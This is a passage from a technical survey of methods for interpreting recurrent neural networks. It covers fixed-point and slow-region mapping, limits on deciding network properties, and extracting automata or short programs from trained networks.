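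Qian and Pehlevan found the same separation between activity and influence in networks optimised for low activity, although these networks also contained feedback connections. The more they emphasised low activity, the more independent directions the recurrent weights used, while the recorded activity still appeared to occupy only a few. Someone looking only at the activity would therefore underestimate how complicated the mechanism was.

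In the extreme solutions, a chain that amplifies the number also amplifies noise. When the researchers penalised sensitivity to noise, activity no longer fell close to zero during the delay. Ordinary training on this task also favours the persistent direction, which is easier to read. But nonlinear networks can use moving codes too. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained a series of networks and penalised each one if the activity of earlier networks could linearly predict its own. On every task tested, the new networks did not rely on fixed points and slow regions to keep track of information, and tended to hold it in directions that changed over time. Some performed better than the usual solutions in difficult conditions outside the training data.

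Information in a recurrent network can move between units over time, so a single probe can miss it. If a probe for confidence fails at the end of a trial, the network may have held that information earlier, or may still hold it in other units. Researchers can check by training a separate probe for each time step and testing each probe at the other steps.

### Equal behaviour can come from different mechanisms

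Some internal differences between networks don't affect what they compute. For example, 16 units can be put in about 21 trillion orders, and if their connections move with them, the network computes exactly the same thing. Other differences do affect behaviour, but may not show up in training. Suppose a network is trained to remember whether an input was positive or negative for up to 20 steps. It could store the sign in an attractor or in a value that loses 5 per cent at each step. Both work in training, but the fading value can fail on longer delays. After 20 steps it is still at 36 per cent of its original size, and its sign is easy to read. After 200 steps, less than one part in 10,000 remains, and a little noise would hide the sign.

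In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) looked for what recurrent networks have in common. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: remembering three bits, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. The networks covered four architectures, including simple networks and LSTMs, with two activation functions and three sizes.

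The researchers first compared the geometry of the networks' activity by measuring how well a linear transformation could align their responses to the same inputs. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function. By this measure, an untrained network could even be more similar to a trained one than two trained networks with different activation functions were to each other.

The researchers then compared the arrangement of fixed points. In the three-bit task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, with unstable points between them. To map how the points were connected, they started the network 100 times near each one and recorded where it went. These maps were very similar across architectures. In the task of adding up a signal, the arrangement still varied with the activation function, and gated networks spread the running total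 over many more directions than simple networks did.

Huang and colleagues studied solution degeneracy, meaning differences between networks that perform the same task equally well. They used only simple tanh networks and trained 3,400 in total, usually 50 per condition, from different random starting weights. To compare dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicted how each network's activity would change, then compared the rules after rotating them to match as closely as possible. To compare weights, they reordered the units so that the recurrent matrices matched as closely as possible, then measured the remaining differences. To compare behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied when the trial or delay was twice as long as in training.

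| Factor that increases | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Fall | Rise | Fall |
| Feature learning | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Network size | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Regularisation | Fall | Fall | Fall |

Feature learning is how much training changes a network's internal representations from their random starting state. The effect of size holds when the strength of feature learning stays the same. Regularisation here means a penalty that favours fewer or simpler connections.

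The two sets of results are compatible. A map of fixed points leaves out distances, speeds and the exact routes between points, so networks can share a map and still differ in the movements that Huang and colleagues measured. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' method also required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so they excluded those with an unusual number. These were less than 10 per cent of the networks but may have been the most different. The shared structure may also partly reflect the training method, since the networks trained to differ from their predecessors worked without fixed points.

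Other studies found differences in kind between networks trained on the same task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) sorted the solutions to each of its tasks into a handful of types, which became visible when the networks had to extrapolate beyond their training. In a two-unit network, it traced the final type back to the starting weights. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) trained networks to produce rhythms in four frequency bands. The units for the slowest rhythm, theta, remained largely separate in every training run, but runs varied in how the other three rhythms shared units and how the network switched between rhythms. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (Clark, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinarily trained network as a single point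 in a vast space of possible solutions.

Someone who sees only a recurrent network's outputs cannot rule out every alternative mechanism with any finite set of tests. With access to the network's internal state, identifying the mechanism becomes a practical problem rather than an impossible one. Because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, a level of self-monitoring is a property of a particular network, not of the task it performs. For example, one network may delay its answer because an internal monitoring signal indicates uncertainty, while another delays every answer to that kind of input.

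### Formal limits and finite precision

There are questions about recurrent networks that no general method can answer. The proofs rely on Turing machines, which are mathematical models of computers with unlimited memory. No procedure can determine for every Turing machine whether it will eventually halt. If a kind of network can imitate any Turing machine, some questions about that kind of network are also unsolvable in general.

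*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine if their values have unlimited precision. Each unit's output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. A unit can store a string of bits in the base-4 digits of its value, using the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The bits 1, 0, 1 become 0.313 in base 4, or about 0.859 in decimal. To add a bit at the front, the network divides the value by four and adds ¼ for a 0 or ¾ for a 1. To read the first bit, it computes 4q − 2 from the value q and limits the result to between 0 and 1. To remove that bit, it multiplies the value by four and subtracts the first digit. Two such stores can represent the parts of a Turing machine's memory to the left and right of its current position.

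Siegelmann and Sontag's 1995 Turing-universal network needed 886 units. *Nine switch-affine neurons suffice for Turing universality* (Siegelmann and Margenstern, 1999) reports that later work reduced this to 96 and then 25, and presents a network with only nine units, of a type that can multiply. Questions about even a very small network can therefore be undecidable. Siegelmann and Sontag show that no general procedure can tell whether a given unit will ever reach zero, or whether a network will ever settle at an equilibrium from a given starting state. The same limit applies to whether a monitor unit will ever become active.

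In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017), Chen, Gilroy and colleagues extended the problem to networks closer to practical language models. Their ReLU networks read one symbol at each step and predict the next, with no extra computation steps between symbols. Chen and colleagues proved that no general method can decide whether every string has the same probability under two such networks, or find the smallest network equivalent to a given one.

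The question of whether two recurrent networks are equivalent shows the main idea. One network's predictions are connected to a simulated machine so that they change only if the machine halts. A second network lacks this connection and always makes the predictions the first would make if the machine never halted. The two networks are equivalent if the machine runs forever and different if it halts, so a general test of equivalence would also solve the halting problem.

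Real networks, however, have finite precision. In the base-4 code, each stored bit takes up two binary digits, so a 32-bit number can hold at most 16 stored bits. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) notes that practical networks soon reach this hardware limit and normally take one step per input, whereas the original proof allowed unlimited steps. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that under these practical limits, networks whose units output only 0 or 1 recognise just the regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Siegelmann and Margenstern note that noisy networks are also typically no more powerful than such machines.

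The questions become decidable when the networks have finitely many states. To test whether two networks are equivalent, a program can start both in their initial states and try every input symbol from each new pair of states it reaches, until no new pairs appear. If the outputs never differ, the networks are equivalent. But a network with 16 units of 32 bits each has 2⁵¹² possible states, or about 10¹⁵⁴, and two such networks have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible pairs. A computer that checked a billion billion states per second would need about 10¹³⁶ seconds to go through the states of just one network, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

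*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) examines how hard it is to determine whether any input leads a state space model, a type of recurrent model, to accept. Many safety checks can be put in this form. For example, to check that a model rejects every input containing a forbidden symbol, a researcher can ask whether it accepts any input that contains one. The problem is undecidable if precision is unlimited or grows even slowly with the length of the input. With a fixed number of bits it is decidable, but for models whose coefficients depend on the input it is PSPACE-complete. A program can then solve it with a manageable amount of memory, but every known method can take exponentially long. If the input also has a fixed maximum length, the problem is NP-complete. A program can quickly check whether the model accepts a given input,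 but no known method quickly finds an accepted input in every case.

These results concern the worst case. The networks that make the problems hard are designed to imitate other machines, whereas a network trained on a simple task may use only a tiny part of its possible states. It is sometimes possible to find exact answers for a small enough network, such as the range of inputs that the one-unit memory can withstand.

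## Mapping fixed points and slow regions

The three fixed points of the one-unit memory are easy to find by hand, but in a network with hundreds of units a computer has to search for fixed points. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) introduced a search method that many later studies have adopted. The method relies on the fact that a nonlinear network behaves almost linearly near any state where its activity hardly changes. A map of these states and the routes between them can explain much of what a network does.

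### The procedure

Start by holding the input constant, either at zero or at its value during one stage of the task. The network then follows a rule F that turns each state h into the next one, and a program looks for states that minimise

q(h) = ½ |F(h) − h|²

The quantity q is half the squared distance that the network's state moves in one step, so it is zero at a fixed point. From each starting state, the program makes small changes to the state until it can't reduce q any further. Researchers usually take hundreds or thousands of starting states from the network's normal runs to find points near the states the network reaches.

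Minimising q can find unstable fixed points, which running the network would miss. In the one-unit memory, it finds all three fixed points, including the unstable one at 0. Searches that start between about −0.44 and +0.44 end at 0, and the rest end at one of the attractors. In larger networks, the points between attractors are often saddles, which attract the state along most directions and repel it along one or a few.

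A search can also end where q is small but not zero. Suppose the one-unit memory has a constant input of +0.55, just above the 0.53 it can withstand. It no longer has a negative fixed point, but q still dips to about 0.00004 near −0.72. Starting from −0.957, the unit moves slowly past this place and takes 26 steps to become positive. Sussillo and Barak call such a place the ghost of a fixed point.

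The next step is to compute the Jacobian at each point and find its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue λ is the factor by which one step multiplies a small displacement along a particular direction. Displacements shrink if the size of λ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, while a pair of complex eigenvalues means that the state also rotates. The formula

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

converts an eigenvalue into a time. After τ steps, a shrinking displacement is down to 37 per cent of its original size.

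| Eigenvalue | Memory in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.17 (the attractors of the one-unit memory) | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

Finally, researchers start the network slightly to either side of each unstable point, along every repelling direction, and record where its state goes. These runs show how the points connect.

### A network that stores three bits

Sussillo and Barak's main example is a network of 1,000 tanh units that stores three bits. Each bit has its own input and output. The input is usually zero but occasionally gives a pulse of +1 or −1, and the output must keep the sign of the latest pulse and ignore pulses meant for the other bits. The researchers ran the network through every possible switch of one bit. They then searched for fixed points from 600 of the states it passed through, with the inputs at zero, and found 26.

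Eight of these points were attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Another 16 were saddles with a single repelling direction. A network started near one of these saddles moved to one memory or another, depending on which side of the saddle it started on. The last two points each had four repelling directions and served no obvious purpose.

To test whether real switches depend on the saddles, the researchers raised the size of the pulse for the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (+1, −1, −1) in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle and eventually crossed to the new memory. The saddle therefore plays the same role as the unstable point at 0 in the one-unit memory. Nobody designed this arrangement, and it is partly redundant. Only 12 pairs of memories differ by one bit, so with 16 saddles some pairs have more than one.

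The method can also work when the state stays far from any fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, using a constant input to select the frequency. For each input, the state circled a fixed point at a distance, but the eigenvalues at that point still predicted the frequency accurately.

Another network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, so it needed to store two numbers that could take any value. It stored them using a sheet of slow points. The state barely moved on this sheet during a trial of about 30 seconds, but drifted noticeably over 1,000 seconds. A true fixed point is often unnecessary because a network only needs to hold a value for as long as the task requires.

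### Line attractors in sentiment classifiers

A network that needs to store only one continuous number can use a line of slow points, called a line attractor. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network on three collections of reviews to classify each review as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 slow points along a single curve. Without input, the state quickly moved to the curve and then almost stopped. A word such as "delicious" pushed it one way along the curve, "mediocre" pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The output depended on where the state ended up.

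The eigenvalues explain how the network remembers the start of a review. Memory lasted about 1,000 tokens along the slowest direction, about 100 along the next two, and less along the rest. By the end of an average review of about 175 words, the slowest direction would keep 84 per cent of the first word's effect and the next two 17 per cent each.

Each eigenvalue has a left eigenvector, which shows how strongly an input moves the state, and a right eigenvector, which shows the direction of that movement. For the slowest direction, the left eigenvector separated positive words from negative ones, and the right eigenvector pointed along the curve. Together they trace the computation from word to output and show that the network mostly counts positive and negative words.

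The explanation is incomplete, though. The linear approximation had an error of around 10 per cent per step, and these errors accumulated until the linear version classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so the poor accuracy came from the approximation rather than from linearity.

Counting words cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". On the Yelp reviews, the gated networks scored 95 to 96 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for a model that ignores word order. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied how a network processes such modifiers in an artificial version of the task, where "not" affects the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The trained network had a line attractor, but its Jacobians also had separate,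 quickly decaying directions for the two words, which an analysis of only the slowest direction would have missed.

### Motifs shared between tasks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained each network on 15 tasks. In one task, the network receives a direction, stores it after the stimulus disappears, and then responds in the same direction. Another task requires a response in the opposite direction. A rule input indicates the task. Apart from noise, the inputs change only between the stages of a trial, so the researchers could map the fixed points and slow regions of each stage separately.

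The researchers found that a ring of fixed points held the remembered direction. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring tilted so that the output layer could read the position on it. To test whether two stages or tasks used the same ring, the researchers changed the input for one into the input for the other in steps of 5 per cent and tracked the fixed points. If the relevant points moved smoothly and stayed stable or unstable as before, the researchers said the two shared a "dynamical motif". Several memory tasks shared one ring, and two categorisation tasks shared a pair of attractors.

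The researchers also silenced groups of units that varied most during particular kinds of task stage, which mainly impaired performance on tasks that relied on the corresponding motif. In another experiment, they trained a network on other tasks and then froze its weights. They trained only a new rule input for a task that required remembering a direction and responding in the opposite one. The network learned quickly if two earlier tasks had given it the motifs for memory and for reversing a direction. Without the reversing motif, it learned slowly or failed.

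These experiments support the idea of reuse better than the geometry alone does, because following fixed points between two inputs can show that tasks share a motif but cannot show that they don't. Even if the fixed points jump along one path between the inputs, they may not jump along every other path. The method also suits these tasks unusually well. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* notes that fixed points can explain each stage because the inputs stay constant within it.

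### Jumps driven by noise

Fixed points explain much less when noise drives the computation. Torre and colleagues trained networks to imitate randomly jumping processes. These networks have a single fixed point without noise, but their outputs depend on several slow regions and the crossings between them.

The researchers most closely examined networks with 150 ReLU units, which received 100 random numbers and produced one of three symbols at every step. The target processes had between two and five hidden conditions, arranged in a chain, in a ring or with every condition connected to every other. A random process has no single correct sequence, so training compared batches of sequences from the network with batches from the target.

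To map the dynamics, the researchers started many short runs from the same state with different noise and counted the steps until the most likely symbol changed. This took more than eight steps in the slow regions, two to eight in the kick-zones and fewer than two during crossings. New noise made runs from a slow region diverge but hardly affected a crossing that had already begun.

In the network with two hidden conditions, two groups of three "kick neurons" started the crossings, one group for each direction. Their total input was strongly negative in the slow regions, so they stayed off. Two larger groups of units accumulated noise and brought the kick neurons close to switching on. A small random push could then activate one group of three, whose units excited one another and inhibited the other group of three.

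The researchers tested this mechanism by altering selected units and repeating runs with the same starting states and noise. Silencing a trio, or removing the noise that reached it through its larger group, trapped the state in its slow region. Doubling either one sent the state past its usual destination. Altering units outside the larger groups did not stop the switching. The trios and their larger groups therefore caused the jumps.

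### More intents than attractors

In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) studied networks that sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or getting a weather forecast. The networks included GRUs (gated recurrent units), which have fewer gates than LSTMs. The researchers searched for fixed points and slow regions from more than 25,000 starting states with zero input.

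| Network | Stable points | Saddles with one repelling direction | Points with more repelling directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Simple, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

None of these networks has a stable point for every intent, but the states at the ends of sentences formed seven compact clusters, each closely aligned with the output weights for one intent. The search may have missed some attractors, or the networks may classify a sentence while their states are still changing. Researchers could check by running a network without input after each sentence. If two clusters then merged, the network would have separated those intents only temporarily.

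The clusters also helped to explain errors that did not show in the overall accuracy. On a set of airline enquiries, 74 per cent of them about flights, a GRU with 64 units was right 94 per cent of the time. It failed on every request about meals, an intent with only six training examples. The states for most of the rare intents had collapsed into one crowded region.

### Where the method fails

Each map describes a constant input, but in normal use the input may change at every step. Suppose the one-unit memory receives +3 and −3 in turn. Its state soon alternates between about +0.86 and −0.86, where a small disturbance lasts about 1.6 steps. Neither state is a fixed point in the maps for inputs of zero, +3 or −3. The map for zero input has attractors at ±0.957, where a small disturbance lasts 0.6 steps, and the maps for constant inputs of +3 and −3 have attractors almost exactly at +1 and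 −1.

Researchers can detect this problem by measuring how far normal runs stay from the mapped points and checking whether the linear rules predict the next few states. Driscoll and colleagues warn that their analysis may not capture tasks with continuously changing inputs, such as tracking. Looped language models avoid part of the problem because the text stays the same while the layers repeat.

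The search can also miss points, since it finds only those that its starting states lead to. If new starting states keep producing new points, the map is incomplete. The Poincaré–Hopf theorem provides another check. In a continuous-time network like Sussillo and Barak's, whose state stays within bounds, fixed points with an even number of repelling directions must outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one, provided that no point is on the border between attracting and repelling. In the three-bit network, the search found ten even points (eight attractors, which have no repelling directions, and two points with four) and 16 odd ones, all saddles with one repelling direction. It must therefore have missed at least seven points. These may not matter for switching bits, but failing to find a point is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

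Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for calling a point slow. Sussillo and Barak used thresholds for q from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴, and Driscoll and colleagues' points have values from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³. At a constant speed, a state with a q of 10⁻³ would travel a distance of 1 in about 22 steps, while one with a q of 10⁻¹⁵ would need about 22 million. The same threshold can also be stricter in one study than another, because q is scaled differently. Maheswaranathan and colleagues and Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues both used 10⁻⁸, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues divided the squared distance by the number of units, and Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues divided it by two. For a network of 200 units, Maheswaranathan and colleagues' threshold therefore allows a squared distance 100 times larger.

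In the self-gated cell c′ = σ(20c − 10) c, q is about 10⁻⁹ at a stored value of 1, so a search with a threshold of 10⁻⁸ would accept this state and one with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ would reject it. The cell keeps most of its value for over 1,000 steps and then loses it. Whether that counts as memory depends on the length of the task. Researchers should therefore compare the speed of a point with the length of a trial and check that their conclusions hold at several thresholds.

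Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, propose replacing slow points with a curve or surface that attracts the state, and fitting a simple nonlinear rule for movement along it. They reanalysed a 100-unit network whose task is to judge one of two cues, depending on the context. Earlier researchers had explained this network with a line attractor. Without sensory input, the supposed line was the slowest path into a single stable point. With a cue present, the network had a stable point for each answer and an unstable point marking the boundary between them. The cue shifted this boundary so that the starting state fell on the correct side. A one-variable rule accurately predicted the network's behaviour. But the method starts from a known fixed point, so researchers still have to find one.

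Computation in transients is the hardest problem because the important events happen while the state is moving quickly, as with the brief effect of "not" and the crossings in the noise-driven networks. It is a warning sign if the output changes far from any point on the map, or if disabling units that hardly affect the fixed points still changes the answer. Researchers can then calculate Jacobians along normal runs, make small changes at different moments, and repeat runs with new noise.

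### Networks that are easier to map

For some kinds of network, researchers can calculate fixed points exactly. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, with one linear rule for each combination of on and off units. If the rule for a combination is h′ = Ah + b, its only possible fixed point is normally

h* = (I − A)⁻¹ b

where I is the identity matrix. A program calculates h* and keeps it only if that state really has the assumed units on and off.

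For example, two ReLU units inhibit each other if a′ = ReLU(1 − 2b) and b′ = ReLU(1 − 2a). If both are on, the equations give an unstable fixed point with each unit at ⅓. If only one is on, its value is 1 and the other's is 0, which gives two stable fixed points. If both were off, each would receive an input of 1 and switch on, so the program discards this case. This list of three fixed points is complete, and finding it requires no choice of threshold or starting states. However, the list doesn't include cycles. When both units start at 0, they alternate forever between 0 and 1, and finding this cycle requires the same calculation for two steps at once.

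A program can check every combination for 16 units, but not for 150. For larger networks, it can check the combinations that occur in normal runs, but the list is then complete only for those combinations.

Low-rank networks simplify the problem by restricting the recurrent weights. In the simplest case, the weight from unit j to unit i is mᵢnⱼ, so the recurrent input to every unit depends on a single number, κ = Σ nⱼhⱼ. With tanh units and no external input or constants, every fixed point satisfies

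κ = Σ nᵢ tanh(mᵢκ)

A researcher can plot both sides of the equation and see every solution, however many units the network has. If the recurrent weight matrix has rank 5, the search for fixed points involves five numbers instead of one for each unit, and specifying the recurrent weights of a 200-unit network takes 2,000 numbers instead of 40,000.

In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) fitted low-rank networks to the activity of other networks. For the task of remembering a direction, their model recovered the kind of ring that Driscoll and colleagues had found. In a separate test with rhythmic inputs, the eigenvalues of the low-rank version reflected the increasing frequency, but those of a version with unrestricted weights did not. A fitted network is still only a hypothesis about the original, and researchers need to test that hypothesis by intervening in the original network.

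### What a map shows about self-monitoring

Fixed points and eigenvalues are most useful for studying Level 1, state feedback, because they show what the state can carry forward and for how long. Level 2, gated control, would appear as content that survives in one part of the state space and fades in another, as in the self-gated cell. The rule inputs of Driscoll and colleagues are not gated control in this sense, because the dynamics are rearranged by the input rather than by the state. The kick neurons of Torre and colleagues respond to the state and change what happens next, but nothing suggests that they estimate how well the network is performing.

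Whether a map reveals a Level 3 monitor depends partly on how long the monitor's signal lasts. For example, the one-unit memory can be given a second unit that detects close calls. If the detector stays on until the next pulse, each stored bit has one stable state with the detector on and another with it off, so the map has four attractors instead of two. If the detector is on only while the memory passes zero, the map has the same two attractors as the memory alone. Even a map with all four attractors does not show what the second unit tracks.

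Researchers can also easily mistake a quantity they can measure for one that the network uses. In the three-bit network, the distance from a saddle indicates how close a switch came to failing, but the network may have no unit that tracks it. In the sentiment classifiers, the position on the line is the evidence for the answer itself, and the map does not show that the networks use it to wait, check or decline to answer.

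A map lets researchers predict where the state will go, but Level 4 requires the network itself to represent that prediction and use it. To test for Level 5, researchers would have to change an internal state and see whether the network's description of it changes. A map can help test for both levels by suggesting in which direction to change the state, when to change it and how long the effect should last.

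## Extracting an automaton or program and checking it

A map of fixed points shows where a network's state goes, but a person still has to work out what the movement computes. Another approach is to replace the network with something a person can read, such as a table of states or a short program, and measure how much the two differ. A replacement can give all the right answers and still omit part of what the network does. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, a review of this work, describes the goal as a model that mimics the network to a satisfactory degree and is more transparent.

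The usual replacement is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. It begins in a fixed start state and accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state. A parity automaton needs only two states, "even" and "odd". A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 switches it.

### Dividing the state into intervals

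In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) divide the range of every unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the state space of N units into qᴺ boxes. A program starts the network in its initial state, tries each input symbol and records which box the state lands in. Each new box becomes a state of the automaton, and the program continues from the exact network state that first reached it. The search ends when every visited box has a next box for every symbol. A standard procedure then merges automaton states that no further input could distinguish.

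The multiplying unit h′ = tanh(2hx) is small enough to treat by hand. Let x be +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1, so that each 1 reverses the sign of h, and let a positive state mean "even". If the unit starts at +0.1 and q is 6, the program finds four states:

| State | Interval | First value reached | Answer | Next after a 0 | Next after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.33 | +0.10 | Even | 1 | 2 |
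| 2 | −0.33 to 0 | −0.20 | Odd | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | −0.67 to −0.33 | −0.38 | Odd | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.33 to 0.67 | +0.38 | Even | 4 | 3 |

States 1 and 4 produce the same outputs whatever input follows, and so do states 2 and 3. Merging each pair gives the two-state parity automaton.

With two or four intervals, the program finds the two correct states straight away. With three, it fails because the middle interval runs from −0.33 to +0.33, and the first symbol takes the unit to either +0.20 or −0.20, both inside that interval. The program records two loops and stops with a single state, which classifies every string as even.

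Even the correct automaton is a poor guide to where the network's state is. After four inputs, the unit's value is always above 0.67 or below −0.67, and the search with q = 6 never reached either of these outer intervals.

Omlin and Giles tested the method on networks of eight units that also multiply the state by the input. They trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton, and extracted automata with q from 2 to 10. Different values of q often gave different automata that all classified the training strings correctly. The smallest of these automata misclassified 0.02 per cent of new random strings of 1,000 symbols, compared with 4.41 per cent for the others and 4.59 per cent for the networks. Omlin and Giles therefore recommend choosing the smallest automaton that fits the training data, although it had no advantage when the networks learned from only 50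 strings.

The automata are more accurate than the networks because an automaton is always in exactly one of its states, whereas a network's state becomes less stable as the string gets longer. This makes the automaton useful for learning the language but less useful for understanding the network, since it leaves out almost all of the network's errors on long strings.

### Queries and counterexamples

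Dividing each unit's range into equal intervals becomes impractical in larger networks, since 50 units with two intervals each already make about 10¹⁵ boxes. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) divides the state space only where the network's behaviour requires it. The method uses Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987), which builds an automaton from two kinds of query: whether the language contains a given string, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposal is wrong, L\* needs a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

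The trained network can answer the first kind of query directly. For parity, L\* learns that the empty string and "0" are even while "1" is odd, so "1" needs a separate state. It then learns that "10" is odd and "11" is even. Both fit the existing states, so it proposes the two-state automaton.

Checking a proposal is much harder, for the same reasons that make it hard to compare two networks, so Weiss and colleagues use an approximation. Their program builds a second, rougher automaton from regions of the network's state space and compares it with the proposal. At first the whole space is one region. In the parity example, the empty string and "1" both lead to this region but to different states in the proposal, so the program runs both strings through the network. The network's answers differ, which matches the proposal, so the region was too coarse and the program splits it between +0.10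 and −0.20. If the network's answer for either string had not matched the proposal, the program would have passed that string to L\* as a counterexample.

Every state in the final automaton therefore reflects a difference that the network showed on an actual input. The automaton may still miss some differences, because the program may stop before it finds them all. In one of 54 tests on randomly generated languages, the program accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network badly. In 36 of the 54 tests, it recovered exactly the language that the network had been trained on, within a limit of 30 seconds. On the same kind of network, the method that uses equal intervals often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing in 1,000 seconds.

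The counterexamples can be more useful than the automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, extraction revealed that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. The extraction never produced a usable automaton. After three minutes, the automaton had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to guessing. This failure suggested that the network had learned something far more complicated than the rule for an email address.

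### Kolen's objection

In the parity example, badly placed intervals produced a wrong automaton. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that the problem is more fundamental, and that the automaton may describe how the observer divides the state space more than it describes the network.

One of Kolen's arguments concerns chaos. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. He started a network of three tanh units from 1,000 states within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the states lay on both sides of the boundary between the two possible outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole attractor. However small the regions are, states in the same region will eventually separate in this way. An extracted automaton would then have to move from one state to several states after the same input,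 which a deterministic automaton cannot do.

His other argument uses a point that moves in a circle at a constant speed. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. A point that takes ten checks to go round produces about five r's and then five l's, and slower points produce longer runs. Over all speeds, the observer collects sequences whose two runs differ in length by at most one symbol. No finite automaton can recognize all such sequences and reject the rest, but a context-free grammar can describe them. If the observer adds a middle region, "c", the sequences contain three runs of matching length, and a context-free grammar is no longer enough. Adding the region changes the point's apparent computational complexity without changing its motion.

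In the main reply, *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, Casey (1996) proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the smallest automaton that can do the same computation. The regions that extraction looks for therefore exist in such a network, but a researcher who does not yet know what a network computes cannot assume the theorem applies.

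Maass and Orponen showed in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce continuous systems such as recurrent networks to the power of finite automata. Casey had reached a similar conclusion for noisy recurrent networks, and later published a correction to his proof. These results help justify extraction because they imply that a finite description exists, but that description may have too many states for anyone to read.

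Das and Mozer avoided the problem by building the division into the network, which learns during training to pull its state towards a set of discrete values. This makes extraction easier for new networks but does not help with networks that are already trained. Some recurrent networks also learn languages that no finite automaton can process, and generalise in ways no automaton would, as Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe in *Representation Beyond Finite States*. An automaton can imitate such a network only up to some limit. When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks trained on balanced parentheses, each new automaton handled parentheses nested one level deeper than the last.

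The method of Weiss and colleagues also meets part of Kolen's objection, because it separates two network states only when some continuation of the input leads to different outputs. Kolen himself relied on this definition of a state. Once researchers have decided which outputs count, they cannot draw the boundaries between states wherever they like. But they still choose the outputs, and in the example of the circling point that choice determined the result.

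### Recovering a program

Even a correct table with thousands of states is hardly easier to read than a matrix of weights. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) try to turn small recurrent networks into short Python programs. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that performs a task with perfect test accuracy. It then rewrites the weights in simpler coordinates without changing the outputs, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

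Next, MIPS looks for bits or whole numbers in the hidden states. If a unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS then writes the network's behaviour as a lookup table from whole numbers to whole numbers and searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce it.

In the network that added two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. The resulting program adds the two digits in each column to the carry from the previous column, and carries a 1 when at least two of these three bits are 1. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

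The change of coordinates can affect whether a person understands the extracted program. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, MIPS without this step produced a correct program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With this step, the program had five variables that passed values from one to the next, and a final instruction that added them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where solving a task meant producing a program with 100 per cent accuracy:

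| Kind of task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | All bits so far; last 2 or 3 bits | Last 4 bits |
| Running total modulo a number | Modulo 3 | Modulo 4 to 8 |
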